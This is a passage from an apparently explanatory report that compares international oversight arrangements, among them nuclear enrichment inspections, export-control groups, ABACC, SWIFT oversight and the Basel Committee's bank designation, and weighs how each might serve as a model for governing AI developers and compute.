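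*Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access* (Gordon, Stewart and colleagues, 1981), a US contribution to the project, reduced 290 combinations of instruments, locations and purposes for a planned plant in Ohio to ten candidate strategies. One idea was for plant staff to carry sealed instruments through the cascade hall while the inspector waited outside. This would have protected the technology best, but the inspector would have needed proof that staff had taken each instrument to the right place and used it properly. Gordon and colleagues thought that might be impracticable.

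The project instead chose "limited-frequency unannounced access", in which inspectors enter the hall themselves, but only a few times a year and with too little warning for the operator to hide an illegal arrangement of pipes. The table shows the usual practice described in *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009).

| Matter | Usual practice |
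|---|---|
| Visits to the cascade hall | 4 to 14 a year, on dates the country cannot predict |
| Notice | About two hours |
| What inspectors do there | Trace the pipes, look for hidden feed or withdrawal equipment, measure radiation, wipe surfaces for uranium particles |
| What stays hidden | Centrifuge rotors, bearings and other internal parts |
| Reference photographs | Kept at the plant, under joint seal of the IAEA and the national authority |
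| Surveillance cameras | Generally not allowed in the hall |
| Other inspections | Monthly, or three to six at random, plus a yearly stocktake |

The scheme works because inspectors can find most evidence of misuse without looking inside the centrifuge casings, where the most secret parts are. To make bomb material, an operator would usually have to connect cascades differently, which an inspector can see from the pipes. Inspectors compare the pipes with the sealed photographs from earlier visits, and the photographs never leave the site.

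Outside the hall, inspectors check the plant's uranium accounts. Uranium arrives and leaves in large steel cylinders. Inspectors weigh and measure a random selection of them, and put tamper-evident seals on cylinders they have checked. The yearly stocktake at a large plant can take ten inspectors five working days.

Operators may protect the centrifuges and other secrets by keeping inspectors to fixed routes and putting up visual barriers, according to the IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants*, a 2019 guide for builders and operators. Under the guide, covers over equipment are acceptable only where restricting access cannot protect a secret. If an operator hides too much, inspectors may be unable to reach a conclusion, and the matter can go to the IAEA's board.

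### What inspectors could miss

Letting inspectors into the hall helps them detect some kinds of cheating but not others. Gordon and colleagues listed the steps an operator would have to take to cheat and asked whether an inspector in the hall might detect each one. The answers below cover only whether access could help, not how likely the inspector was to succeed.

| Step | Making bomb-grade or other highly enriched uranium | Making undeclared reactor-grade uranium |
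|---|---|---|
| Altering the cascades | Yes, if the inspector sees a change from the declared design | Yes, on the same condition |
| Running them | Yes | No |
| Withdrawing and storing the product | Yes | Only if the inspector sees the cylinders |
| Taking it out of the building | No | No |

The weak point in monitoring enrichment plants is undeclared reactor-grade uranium, because a plant making more of its normal product than it declared looks the same as one making the declared amount. The extra uranium is not bomb material, but much of the enrichment work is already done, so a small secret plant would have less left to do.

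The visits are also infrequent compared with the time an operator needs. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched form, the amount it treats as enough for one weapon, within a month. If inspectors came on random days four times a year, the chance of at least one visit in a given 30-day period would be about 29%, and with fourteen visits it would be about 70%. Some countries also bar these inspections at night, at weekends or on holidays, so operators there know that inspectors won't come at those times.

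Inspectors can make up for some of this by wiping surfaces to collect particles of highly enriched uranium, which can remain long after the operator has put the pipes back. Even an inspector who comes late may still find them. The IAEA found such particles in Iran in 2003, but many had arrived on second-hand equipment from Pakistan. A particle can therefore show that somebody enriched uranium, but not who did it or where.

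Large plants also make uranium harder to account for. The IAEA tries to detect the loss of 75 kg of uranium-235 in natural, depleted or reactor-grade uranium within a year. A plant the size of Almelo in 2007, making 4.5% fuel and leaving 0.25% in the waste, would take in about 33 tonnes of uranium-235 a year. An error of little more than 0.2% in measuring that flow would equal 75 kg. As plants grow, inspectors therefore need better scales and samples to detect the same loss.

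The IAEA has tried to keep up by making inspections less predictable. At some plants, the operator reports each movement of uranium to an electronic "mailbox", usually within a day, and cannot alter the entry afterwards. The operator then holds the uranium cylinder for a fixed time in case inspectors want to examine it. Because inspectors may arrive at any point during that time, a few random visits can discourage false entries about any of the cylinders.

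None of this detects a plant that the government has not declared. Iran was building one at Natanz when an exiled opposition group exposed it in 2002. Since 1997 the IAEA has offered states an extra agreement, the Additional Protocol, under which they also declare activities such as making centrifuge rotors and let inspectors visit many more places. But joining is voluntary, and even a declared stock can go unchecked. In July 2025, after the military attacks on Iranian nuclear sites, the IAEA told Iran that verification of its highly enriched uranium was already overdue (IAEA, 2026).

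The inspection scheme at first bound only the six states that had agreed to it, though inspectors later used it as a model for plants elsewhere. The group had no authority over the largest operator, Russia. Laughter put Russia's centrifuge capacity in 2007 at 20 million SWU a year, about two-thirds of the world total, against 9.3 million in the six states. The Soviet Union had stayed out of the project, and as a recognised nuclear-weapon state it had no duty under the NPT to accept inspections.

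### Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

Argentina and Brazil have run their own inspections through a two-state forum for more than thirty years. They had been regional rivals, and each had developed enrichment technology without putting it under full international inspection. Civilian presidents began to ease their mutual suspicion in the 1980s. Brazil's José Sarney visited Argentina's enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu in 1987, and Argentina's Raúl Alfonsín visited Brazil's naval enrichment centre the next year.

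In July 1991 Brazil and Argentina agreed to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and created the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) to verify that they did. The agency is based in Rio de Janeiro. Each government appoints two of the four members of its governing commission, and the post of secretary alternates between the two nationalities each year.

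ABACC keeps its permanent staff small by borrowing most of its inspectors, roughly a hundred specialists, from the nuclear authorities and laboratories of Brazil and Argentina. Each country's specialists inspect the other's plants. They know the technology and have a strong reason to be thorough. They are also the people best able to use a stolen design, but that is less of a worry when both countries already have working centrifuges or an equivalent.

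Under mutual inspection, two governments could agree to overlook each other's breaches, and outsiders would have no way of knowing. Argentina and Brazil addressed this by bringing in the IAEA through a four-party agreement, which they signed in December 1991. The agreement took effect in March 1994 and covers all nuclear material in both countries (Marzo, 2021). The IAEA and the Argentine-Brazilian agency, ABACC, often inspect together and share equipment, but each has to reach its own conclusions.

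In *Afternoon Session*, from ISIS, a US research group on nuclear weapons, a participant recalls that the technical staff were surprised when their governments asked them to negotiate with the IAEA so soon. Brazil's Congress then took two years to approve the resulting agreement. The participant thought the delay helped because ABACC could get its own inspections running before the IAEA arrived.

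ABACC's workload has been steady. According to its own timeline, it completed its 1,000th inspection by 2000, its 2,000th by 2009 and its 3,000th by 2018, or about 110 a year, which is manageable for two states with modest nuclear industries. At ABACC's thirtieth anniversary, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, credited it with helping to end a possible arms race, but added that both countries' nuclear programmes had grown a great deal and would benefit from safeguards to match.

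ABACC faced its hardest public test in 2004 at Brazil's new enrichment plant in Resende. Brazil had put panels around the centrifuges and would not remove them for IAEA inspectors, because it wanted to protect a design its navy had developed. Critics suspected it of hiding where the design had come from. After months of talks, the IAEA accepted a compromise that kept the centrifuges covered but gave inspectors a better view of the pipes and valves.

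The dispute mattered even though Resende was small by world standards. Laughter gives its planned capacity as 120,000 SWU a year, enough for 24 bombs. The compromise followed the logic of the Hexapartite scheme, under which inspectors needed to see how the machines were connected but not how they worked. The IAEA still insisted on looking for itself even though a trusted bilateral inspectorate existed, and Brazil, despite its friendly relations with Argentina, did not agree to show the IAEA everything.

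Neither country has joined the Additional Protocol. The Cyber Policy Portal records that since June 2011 the main group of nuclear exporters has treated the two countries' four-party agreement as politically equivalent to the protocol. The two governments thus gained this recognition without giving the IAEA the wider access that other states have accepted.

### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

Supplier states also control exports, because inspecting declared plants does not stop a government from buying parts for a secret one. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In response, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United States and West Germany met in London the next year to agree on common rules. This group of seven became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The United States and the Soviet Union could both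 join despite their rivalry because both wanted fewer nuclear-armed states.

The members keep lists of nuclear equipment and of ordinary industrial goods that could serve a weapons programme. Before allowing an export, a member checks the buyer. If it refuses the export, it tells the other members so that they do not make the sale instead. Each government applies the rules through its own export law. The rules are not a treaty, and the group has no inspectors or power to punish a member.

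The rules are strictest for enrichment technology. Under the guidelines reproduced by EDAM (2012), a Turkish think tank, suppliers should authorise its transfer only if the buyer belongs to the NPT and complies fully with it. The buyer also must not be the subject of an open IAEA case for breaking its safeguards agreement.

These lists were hard to write even when suppliers shared an interest. The Zangger Committee, an older group that interprets the NPT's export rules, added specific centrifuge parts to its list only in 1984, after the Hexapartite project had ended. NonproArchive's *Pages 38-39 from FCO 151_47* (2023) describes a British file on talks about such controls, in which Belgium, Italy, Japan and Switzerland doubted that the committee and the treaty gave them a firm enough basis but took part because they accepted the political need.

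The suppliers' group grew as more countries learned to make the goods, and as former customers became suppliers. The IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (1992) lists 26 governments that notified the agency of the guidelines that June. Argentina and Brazil, once targets of the controls, joined in the 1990s. China joined in 2004 and Serbia in 2013, bringing the total to 48.

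As the group grew, its rules became more useful, because a buyer turned away by one member had fewer other places to go. But the group decides by consensus, so growth also raised the number of governments that can block a decision, from seven in 1975 to 48 today. Members have still reached agreement at times. On India, they approved an exception to the rules but have also deadlocked.

In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group made an exception for India, the country whose nuclear test had led to the group's creation. Members were not supposed to sell India reactors or fuel, because it had nuclear weapons and had not joined the NPT. The United States wanted closer relations with India and a share of its market, and pressed the other members to exempt it. Several smaller members held out for conditions, then gave way. The group allowed the trade partly in return for India placing its civilian plants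 under IAEA inspection.

India applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2016, and Pakistan, China's ally, applied at about the same time. China has blocked India's application since, arguing that members should belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. If India had joined before China did in 2004, China could not have stopped it, and India could now veto Pakistan's application. The order in which states join a forum that decides by consensus can therefore matter as much as the entry rule.

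China has also shown how loosely the rules bind a powerful member. After joining, it agreed to build more reactors in Pakistan, a country the guidelines exclude, and argued that an earlier contract covered them. Other members objected but could not overrule it.

### Suppliers outside the club

A network run by the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan bypassed the group almost entirely. In the 1970s Khan worked for a Dutch engineering firm that served Urenco. He took centrifuge designs and the names of component makers back to Pakistan, where he built the enrichment plant at Kahuta. From the late 1980s his network sold designs and equipment to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

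Some of the network's supplies came from places where the group's rules did not apply. A factory in Malaysia, which was not a member, made thousands of centrifuge parts for Libya, and traders in Dubai handled shipments. But it also used engineers and middlemen from Germany, Switzerland and other member states, some of whom sold goods just below the specifications on the control lists. American and British intelligence had to uncover the network. In October 2003 the authorities stopped a ship carrying parts to Libya, which gave up its weapons programme that December.

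The Congressional Research Service's *Managing the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* cites the network's sales as evidence that determined states pursued secret programmes despite thirty years of effort to limit access to enrichment. The effort still had some value. Libya had bought a great deal of equipment but had no working enrichment plant when it gave up, because assembling and running thousands of centrifuges takes skills that the network could not ship. Export controls also forced buyers to use slow, expensive routes that exposed them to discovery.

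The case showed the limits of what a group of suppliers can do by itself. Once Pakistan could make centrifuges, it became a supplier that wasn't bound by the group's rules, and any country with good machine tools could become a subcontractor. In April 2004 the UN Security Council responded with Resolution 1540, which requires every state to control exports of materials and equipment for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The suppliers had written the detailed rules, but they needed a universal body to extend a duty to countries outside their group, and many of those countries have been slow to carry it out.

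### How well the comparison fits AI

Advocates of an "IAEA for AI" draw on this history, and the comparison fits computer chips best. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that advanced chips and nuclear material both have civilian and military uses, require large investments, can be counted and come from a concentrated supply chain, but it stresses that the limits of the comparison matter just as much.

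*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that a government can monitor and control a training run much as inspectors monitor enrichment, despite the objection that software is too intangible to inspect. It also notes that the IAEA's first inspection rules covered only research reactors and small power reactors, so rules that start narrow can be expanded later.

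Inspections of data centres could follow the Hexapartite scheme, under which inspectors trace an enrichment plant's pipes but leave the centrifuge rotors alone. Inspectors might visit a data centre at two hours' notice, count the chips, check the power supply and network links against a declaration, and leave without seeing a model's weights or the code that trained it. The visit could confirm that a developer had not built an undeclared cluster of chips at that site.

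It would be much worse at showing what the chips were doing. An enrichment plant operator who wants bomb-grade uranium has to rearrange pipes, which takes time and is visible. A developer can switch the same chips from serving customers to training a forbidden model by changing software, and can pause the job before inspectors arrive. Training also leaves no physical traces like the uranium dust that inspectors can collect at an enrichment plant. The inspectors would have to rely on computer logs, which the developer could falsify unless the hardware recorded its own activity in a form nobody could alter.

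*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) makes a broader version of this objection. IAEA inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, and the paper argues that an AI agency without anything comparable would copy the institution but not its ways of establishing facts. That seems right for claims about how a model behaves or whether a company has tested it properly, but less persuasive for a limit on the number of chips, which inspectors could count.

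A limit on chips or computation, though, would be a less reliable safeguard than a limit on enrichment. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb changes little, whereas developers keep learning to build more capable models with less computation, as Moonshot did with Kimi K2 Thinking. An AI inspectorate would have to revise its thresholds constantly, and its members would have to agree to each revision.

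AI models are also much easier to copy than enrichment plants. Khan's customers still needed years to build a plant after receiving designs and parts, whereas anyone with a stolen or published model needs only hardware to run it. Export controls on chips could limit how many copies a buyer runs, but could not prevent the copying.

Enforcement would be a problem even if the inspections worked. As *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) explains, the IAEA can inspect and report, but only the UN Security Council can impose sanctions or authorise force. The United States and China, home to the leading developers, each have a veto there. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which favours the IAEA model for AI, accepts that the model's supporters still have to decide what inspectors would certify, what would trigger closer scrutiny and how the response would escalate.

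The largest difference is who must accept inspection. The NPT obliges countries without nuclear weapons to admit inspectors, while the five recognised nuclear powers choose which of their plants to offer. An AI agreement that similarly favoured the leading countries would subject Mistral to inspection but exempt OpenAI and Moonshot. A useful agreement would have to start with the developers in those leading countries.

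There is a small precedent for that. In the 1960s West Germany and Japan complained that inspections would expose their nuclear industries to costs and spying that American companies would escape. In response, President Lyndon Johnson offered in 1967 to put American civilian plants under IAEA inspection too. At the end of the Hexapartite talks, the United States and Britain agreed to apply the new scheme to their centrifuge plants. They did so to keep allies in the system, and they gave up little military information because the inspections did not cover their weapons plants.

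## Global banks and the SWIFT payment-messaging company

Central banks and bank supervisors oversee international companies through committees and informal agreements, and rely on each company's home state to enforce their decisions. They have no inspectorate like the IAEA. They use one arrangement for SWIFT, a single Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks, and another for the 29 banks whose failure could do the most damage to the world economy. Comparing the two arrangements helps to separate the problems of overseeing any global company from those that come with overseeing many.

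### One company, one lead overseer

When a bank in Nairobi pays a customer of a bank in Osaka, SWIFT carries the instruction, and the money moves between accounts that banks hold with each other. According to *Verslag van de eerste lezing*, a Belgian parliamentary report (Vermeersch and Piedboeuf, 2025), SWIFT's general counsel testified that the network connects more than 11,500 institutions in over 200 countries, and that banks use it to transfer a sum equal to the world's annual output about every three days.

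SWIFT is a cooperative owned by its users and based near Brussels, so Belgium is its home state. In 1997 the central banks of the G10, a group of eleven countries, formally agreed to oversee the company together. According to the National Bank of Belgium's *Oversight of SWIFT* (2006), they concluded that a joint group led by Belgium would best serve their shared interest in financial stability. The National Bank became the lead overseer, which supervises SWIFT on behalf of the group and reports to the other central banks.

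The National Bank of Belgium has a protocol with SWIFT and a separate memorandum of understanding with each of the other central banks that take part in overseeing the company, according to the European Central Bank (ECB 2005), which is one of them. These other central banks have no direct agreement with SWIFT.

If SWIFT wanted to move part of its network to new software, a team at the National Bank, which follows the company daily, would obtain the plans and pass them to the other overseers. A technical group of specialists from the G10 central banks would examine the plans, a senior group would decide what to ask of SWIFT, and a third group would take the conclusions to SWIFT's board and managers. *Swift cooperative oversight group operational risks high-level expectations (HLE)*, a Financial Forum article by the National Bank's head of SWIFT oversight, describes these roles and lists the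 five subjects on which the overseers have set expectations: risk management, information security, reliability, technology planning and communication with users.

By 2012 many central banks outside the G10 also depended on SWIFT. That year the overseers set up a wider Oversight Forum to share information with more of them, according to SWIFT. China's and India's central banks were among those that joined. Eligibility depends on a country's share of SWIFT traffic and on membership of an existing international committee on payments. The forum discusses the overseers' findings and priorities, but the G10's senior group still makes the decisions.

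The G10 gave more countries information without giving them a veto, which the Nuclear Suppliers Group has never managed to do. But most of the 200 countries that use SWIFT still have no seat, and the newer members have to accept decisions that others made.

### From persuasion to law

For almost three decades the overseers had no enforceable rules for SWIFT. Article 8 of the National Bank's 1998 statute gave it the task of ensuring that payment systems worked well. But Van den Heuvel (2024) explains in *Wetsvoorstel houdende het toezicht op aanbieders van financiële berichtendiensten* that the bank relied on "moral suasion", which meant talking to a company and pressing it to follow standards that were not law. Central banks had some informal leverage because they use SWIFT themselves and many supervise the banks that own it.

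Van den Heuvel, the Belgian legislator who sponsored a bill to formalize oversight of SWIFT, argued that oversight based on goodwill was no longer enough for some financial infrastructure. The standards for SWIFT dated from 2005, before much of the present concern about cyberattacks. Another legislator, Lode Vereeck, asked what was going wrong at the company. SWIFT's general counsel replied that the existing oversight worked and that no recent event had prompted the bill, but he still thought a formal framework made sense.

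Belgium's parliament passed the law in April 2025. It covers any provider in Belgium that averaged at least a billion financial messages a year over the previous three calendar years, according to the Belgian Chamber of Representatives' *Wetsvoorstel houdende het toezicht op aanbieders van financiële berichtendiensten* (2025). Only SWIFT is large enough to qualify. Providers must report their figures to the National Bank by April each year, and the government can change the threshold on the bank's advice.

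The law lets the National Bank demand any SWIFT data it considers relevant. It also requires a whistleblower channel and a two-tier board with some independent members. In *The 2025 financial and market infrastructures and payment services report*, Goret and de Guzman (2025) expected the bank to designate SWIFT formally in 2026, after which all the provisions would apply. The G10 arrangement stays in place, and the National Bank can now enforce what the overseers previously only requested.

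Only Belgium could pass such a law, but the G10 central banks overseeing SWIFT agreed on its content before the bill went to parliament and gave its sponsors technical help. Belgium had its own reason to share influence. Van den Heuvel repeatedly stressed the importance of keeping SWIFT anchored in the country, which would be harder if large users stopped trusting Belgian supervision.

Governments could copy this model for AI, with Washington as lead overseer of the American developers and Beijing of the Chinese ones. But the G10 central banks were already close partners, and none of them had a rival to SWIFT to protect. The Belgian law also applies only in Belgium. China and Russia have built their own payment-messaging systems, and if one of these took much of SWIFT's traffic, the G10 would have no lead overseer in that country to rely on.

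### Two problems outside the overseers' remit

In June 2006 newspapers revealed that the US Treasury had been subpoenaing SWIFT records since the attacks of September 2001 to trace terrorists' money. SWIFT kept a copy of its data in the United States, which made the data subject to American law. The National Bank responded that central banks were concerned with keeping financial infrastructure safe and reliable, and the overseers treated the subpoenas as outside their job. SWIFT later opened a data centre in Switzerland so that messages within Europe no longer had to be copied to the United States, and in 2010 the EU and the United States agreed conditions for further access.

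The second problem was a gap in security. In February 2016 thieves broke into the computers of Bangladesh's central bank and used its SWIFT connection to send 35 payment orders, worth almost $1 billion, to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where the central bank kept an account. The New York Fed carried out five of them, worth $101 million, before anyone stopped the rest. Bangladesh recovered $20 million from Sri Lanka, but $81 million reached the Philippines, where most of it disappeared through casinos.

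The thieves had taken over a customer's terminal without breaking into SWIFT's own network, and the messages looked genuine to everyone who received them. The G10 overseers had concentrated on SWIFT itself and left each customer's security to that customer and its national supervisor. Bangladesh was not represented even in the wider forum.

SWIFT responded with a Customer Security Programme, which sets mandatory controls for every institution on the network. Customers must declare each year whether they meet them, and since 2021 they have had to support the declaration with an independent assessment. A bank can ask to see a trading partner's declaration before accepting its payment orders, and SWIFT can report non-compliant customers to their national supervisors.

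The programme applies to institutions in countries whose governments take no part in the oversight, because any bank that wants to use SWIFT has to accept its terms. The Oversight Forum now discusses the programme as part of its regular work. AI developers could impose similar conditions on customers who run powerful agents, though a customer can change AI supplier much more easily than a bank can leave SWIFT.

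### A college that failed

In the 1980s the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI), founded in 1972, was one of the world's fastest-growing banks, but it had no effective lead overseer. Its holding company and one of its two main banks were in Luxembourg, and the other main bank was in the Cayman Islands. Its managers worked largely from London, and it operated in about 70 countries. Until 1987 the two main banks had different auditors, so neither firm saw the whole group.

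Luxembourg was legally BCCI's home state, but the bank did very little business there, and Luxembourg's small supervisory office could not follow the rest. The Bank of England supervised the British branches but did not accept responsibility for the group. In 1987, supervisors from Britain, Luxembourg, Spain and Switzerland agreed to form a college, a standing group of the authorities that share responsibility for one company. Others joined later.

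The college let supervisors share information, but none of them had both the authority and the staff to examine the whole bank, so BCCI could hide losses by moving loans and deposits between its subsidiaries. Membership may have made matters worse by letting each supervisor assume that the others were watching the parts it could not see. In June 1991 the auditor Price Waterhouse reported massive fraud to the Bank of England, and on 5 July authorities in several countries closed the bank.

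The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, in which national supervisors agree standards for international banks, drew up four rules in 1992 to prevent a repeat:

- A capable home authority should supervise every international bank on a consolidated basis, meaning that it examines the whole group, including foreign branches and subsidiaries.
- A bank should get permission from both its home supervisor and the host supervisor, the one in the country it is entering, before it opens there.
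- Home supervisors should have the right to collect information from a bank's foreign offices.
- A host that finds any of these conditions missing can restrict the bank or keep it out.

The fourth rule makes the others enforceable, because although no international body can order Luxembourg to hire more bank examiners, regulators in New York or London can refuse a bank whose home supervisor is inadequate. The US Congress had already adopted this approach in 1991, when it told the Federal Reserve that it should generally admit foreign banks only if their home authorities supervised them on a consolidated basis. In 1995 the EU required banks to have their head offices in the member state where they were registered, so a bank could no longer register in one country and be run from another.

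Similar rules for AI would need a home authority with access to all of a developer's work, including models it trains or runs abroad. The rules would also give countries where the developer sells its products a reason to examine that authority as well as the developer.

### Doubling the Basel Committee

The governors of the G10 central banks set up the Basel Committee at the end of 1974, after a German bank, Herstatt, failed partway through a day's currency trades and left banks elsewhere unpaid. The committee has no treaty or legal powers. Its members decide by consensus, and each must then put the decisions into its own law.

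At the start of 2009 the committee had members from 13 countries, the 11 in the G10 plus Luxembourg and Spain. The financial crisis had begun largely among these countries' banks, but the damage had spread to countries with no say in the rules. In March the committee invited Australia, Brazil, China, India, Mexico, Russia and South Korea to join. In June it added Argentina, Hong Kong, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Africa and Turkey, bringing the total to 27.

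The committee could still reach agreement after doubling in size. It published Basel III, a stricter set of rules on banks' capital and liquidity, in December 2010, only a year and a half after the second group of invitations. But the crisis had made agreement more urgent, and the committee didn't settle the last major parts until 2017. Consensus may also be easier in Basel than among nuclear suppliers, because a member that dislikes a standard can choose not to block it and then adopt it late or in a weaker form.

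Members of the Basel Committee have reviewed each other's rules since 2012 and published the results, to discourage departures from the Basel standards. In 2014 the reviewers judged the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant". The committee could not fine the EU or expel its EU members, and the EU kept several of the departures.

The timing of the enlargement also mattered. China joined the committee two years before its first bank appeared on the list of globally important ones, so its supervisor was already a member when that bank and four later ones were listed. By contrast, China had been a nuclear supplier long before it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

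### Colleges for healthy banks, groups for failing ones

Despite the failure of BCCI's college, the leaders of the G20 called in November 2008 for a college for every major international bank, and supervisors had set up more than thirty by the following autumn. The home supervisor now chairs each college, which settles who is responsible, a question BCCI's college could not resolve. A large bank may have a core college for the countries where it does most business and a wider one for the others. Members compare their findings and plan joint inspections, but outside the EU a college generally cannot overrule the home supervisor.

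Colleges deal mainly with healthy banks. In 2011 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), a body of finance ministries, central banks and supervisors that the G20 created in 2009, called for each globally important bank to have a crisis management group as well. This group plans for the bank's failure and includes supervisors, central banks, finance ministries and resolution authorities, which close or restructure failing banks.

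The group agrees in advance how the home authority would impose losses on investors while the bank's essential services continued. It also works out what each host would have to do, such as recognising the home authority's orders under local law. Officials from the United States and Britain, which host many foreign banks, have to keep up with many of these groups.

### How a bank is designated

The FSB has published a list of global systemically important banks every year since November 2011. It uses a Basel Committee method that estimates how much damage a bank's failure would do, without considering how likely the bank is to fail. The committee collects figures from a sample of about 75 of the world's largest banks, plus any others on the previous list.

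The score uses thirteen indicators in five equally weighted categories. For each indicator, the committee divides the bank's figure by the total for the sample. An imaginary bank with €600 billion of claims on foreigners, out of a sample total of €20 trillion, has a 3% share. If it also owes foreigners €360 billion, out of a sample total of €20 trillion, its share of those liabilities is 1.8%, and its score for cross-border activity is the average, 2.4%. The table gives invented shares for the other categories.

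| Category | Indicators | What they measure | Example bank's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-border activity | 2 | Claims on foreigners and debts to them | 2.4% |
| Size | 1 | Total exposures | 1.8% |
| Interconnectedness | 3 | Lending to and borrowing from other financial firms, securities issued | 1.6% |
| Substitutability | 4 | Payments, custody, underwriting and trading that other firms would struggle to take over | 0.9% |
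| Complexity | 3 | Private derivatives, assets that are hard to value, securities held for trading or sale | 1.3% |
| Average | | | 1.6% |

The committee expresses the average in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, so this bank scores 160. That is above the cutoff of 130, so the bank goes on the list, in the lowest of five 100-point groups, called buckets. It must hold extra capital, meaning shareholders' money that can absorb losses, worth 1% of its assets after weighting them for risk. If those weighted assets came to €400 billion, the bank would need an extra €4 billion in capital.

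The bank could leave the list by selling enough of its foreign business to cut its cross-border share from 2.4% to 0.8%, which would lower its score from 160 to 128. Its score would also fall to 128 if every total for the sample grew by 25% while the bank stayed the same size.

Supervisors can use their judgement to add a bank that scores below the cutoff of 130. However large the industry became, no more than 76 banks could reach the cutoff at once, because the shares in each category add up to 100%. A yearly list of AI developers could limit its caseload in the same way. The weakness is that if all the banks doubled their risks together, every score would stay the same, and no bank would have to hold a larger percentage of extra capital.

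Banks can also game the test, because most of the figures describe a single day at the end of the year. Researchers have found that some banks shrink their trading business in the last weeks of December. In 2024 the committee proposed using averages over the year instead. Outsiders can check the arithmetic because the Basel Committee (2025) publishes the sample totals and each bank's indicators.

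### The 2026 list

The FSB published its latest list on 25 November 2026. The table is based on Portfolio's Hungarian report *Megjelent a világ legfontosabb bankjainak a névsora, mutatjuk a listát* (2026), which includes the full ranking.

| Bucket | Extra capital | Banks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.5% | None |
| 4 | 2.5% | JPMorgan Chase |
| 3 | 2.0% | Bank of America, BNP Paribas, Citigroup, HSBC, Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC) |
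| 2 | 1.5% | Agricultural Bank of China, Bank of China, Barclays, China Construction Bank, Crédit Agricole, Goldman Sachs, UBS |
| 1 | 1.0% | Bank of Communications, Bank of New York Mellon, BPCE, Deutsche Bank, ING, Mitsubishi UFJ (MUFG), Mizuho, Morgan Stanley, Royal Bank of Canada, Santander, Société Générale, Standard Chartered, State Street, Sumitomo Mitsui, Toronto Dominion, Wells Fargo |

The regulators try to keep the top bucket empty so that the prospect of a 3.5% requirement discourages the largest banks from growing further. Banks on the list must also hold debt that authorities can write down or turn into shares if the bank fails, and help plan for that failure.

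The 29 banks are based in ten countries but have only seven home supervisors, because the European Central Bank directly supervises the seven banks in the euro area. The United States has eight banks on the list and China has five. Home supervisors therefore do most of the monitoring of individual banks, and the FSB and the Basel Committee do not have to send inspectors to any of them.

Only two banks changed buckets in 2026. BNP Paribas moved up from the second to the third, and MUFG moved down from the second to the first. 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026), a Chinese financial report, relays the FSB's explanation that scores moved mainly because the banks' business changed, with complexity having the largest effect.

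The list has no legal force until a home authority applies it. France's regulator told BNP Paribas that its 2% requirement would begin in January 2028, based on figures from the end of 2025, according to Boursorama's *BNP Paribas maintenu sur la liste G-SIB de l'ACPR* (2026). A requirement can take effect two years after the activity that caused it, which would be a very long delay in AI. BNP Paribas also faces a separate European buffer that will reach 2% on the same date. Only the higher of the two applies, so moving up a bucket may not raise the bank's total risk-based requirement.

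Home authorities can also depart from the FSB's figures. The Federal Reserve sets the buffers for American banks (Gandel 2026, *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises*), and it has used a second formula that often gives a higher number.

The first list, in 2011, also had 29 banks, but seven of them have gone. Dexia was being broken up, Credit Suisse failed, and Commerzbank, Lloyds, Nordea, Royal Bank of Scotland and UniCredit dropped off as their scores fell or regulators treated their European business differently. Four Chinese banks, two Canadian banks and Standard Chartered have replaced them. BPCE left in 2017 and came back the next year. The forum has coped with this turnover without renegotiating its membership because all the newcomers came from countries that already belonged.

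### Credit Suisse and the plan nobody used

Credit Suisse was in the lowest bucket when it collapsed in March 2023. After years of scandals and losses, customers had withdrawn more than 100 billion Swiss francs in the last quarter of 2022. On 15 March the chairman of its largest shareholder, Saudi National Bank, ruled out investing more, and the share price plunged. Switzerland's central bank lent Credit Suisse about 50 billion francs, but withdrawals continued.

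The bank still met its capital requirements. The extra buffer was meant to absorb losses, and it could not stop customers from losing confidence and moving their deposits within hours.

Swiss authorities had prepared a resolution plan with foreign members of Credit Suisse's crisis management group that would have wiped out shareholders and turned about 73 billion francs of bonds into new capital. Instead, on Sunday 19 March, the government announced that UBS would buy Credit Suisse for about 3 billion francs. It promised to cover up to 9 billion francs of UBS's losses and used emergency powers to guarantee further central bank loans.

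The Swiss regulator also wrote off about 16 billion francs of one type of bond, even though shareholders, who normally lose their money first, received something. In October 2025 a Swiss court ruled that the write-off was unlawful, and the regulator appealed.

An FSB review in October 2023 found that years of planning had helped. The foreign authorities knew each other and the bank, and the Swiss could have carried out the resolution plan if the sale had fallen through. But the review also found that there were legal obstacles to converting the bonds, particularly under American securities law, and that countries outside the crisis management group needed to be kept better informed. Switzerland had also lacked a permanent law allowing the state to guarantee emergency loans to a bank of that size.

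The Swiss government feared that using the plan would spread panic to other banks, soon after several American banks had failed. It may have been right, and foreign governments welcomed the takeover. But after more than a decade of joint preparation, Switzerland chose a different solution over a weekend. No member of the group could have forced it to follow the plan.

The colleges and crisis groups also had not made up for weaknesses in home-country supervision. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2024 that the regulator had granted Credit Suisse concessions on capital that made its position look stronger than it was. Host-country supervisors depended on that regulator for their view of the whole bank.

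Some host countries had already taken precautions. Since 2016 the Federal Reserve has required the largest foreign banks, including Credit Suisse, to put their American subsidiaries under a separate US holding company with its own capital. That protects American creditors if a home government puts its own depositors first. It also leaves the parent bank with less money to send wherever a crisis begins.

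## Large passenger aircraft

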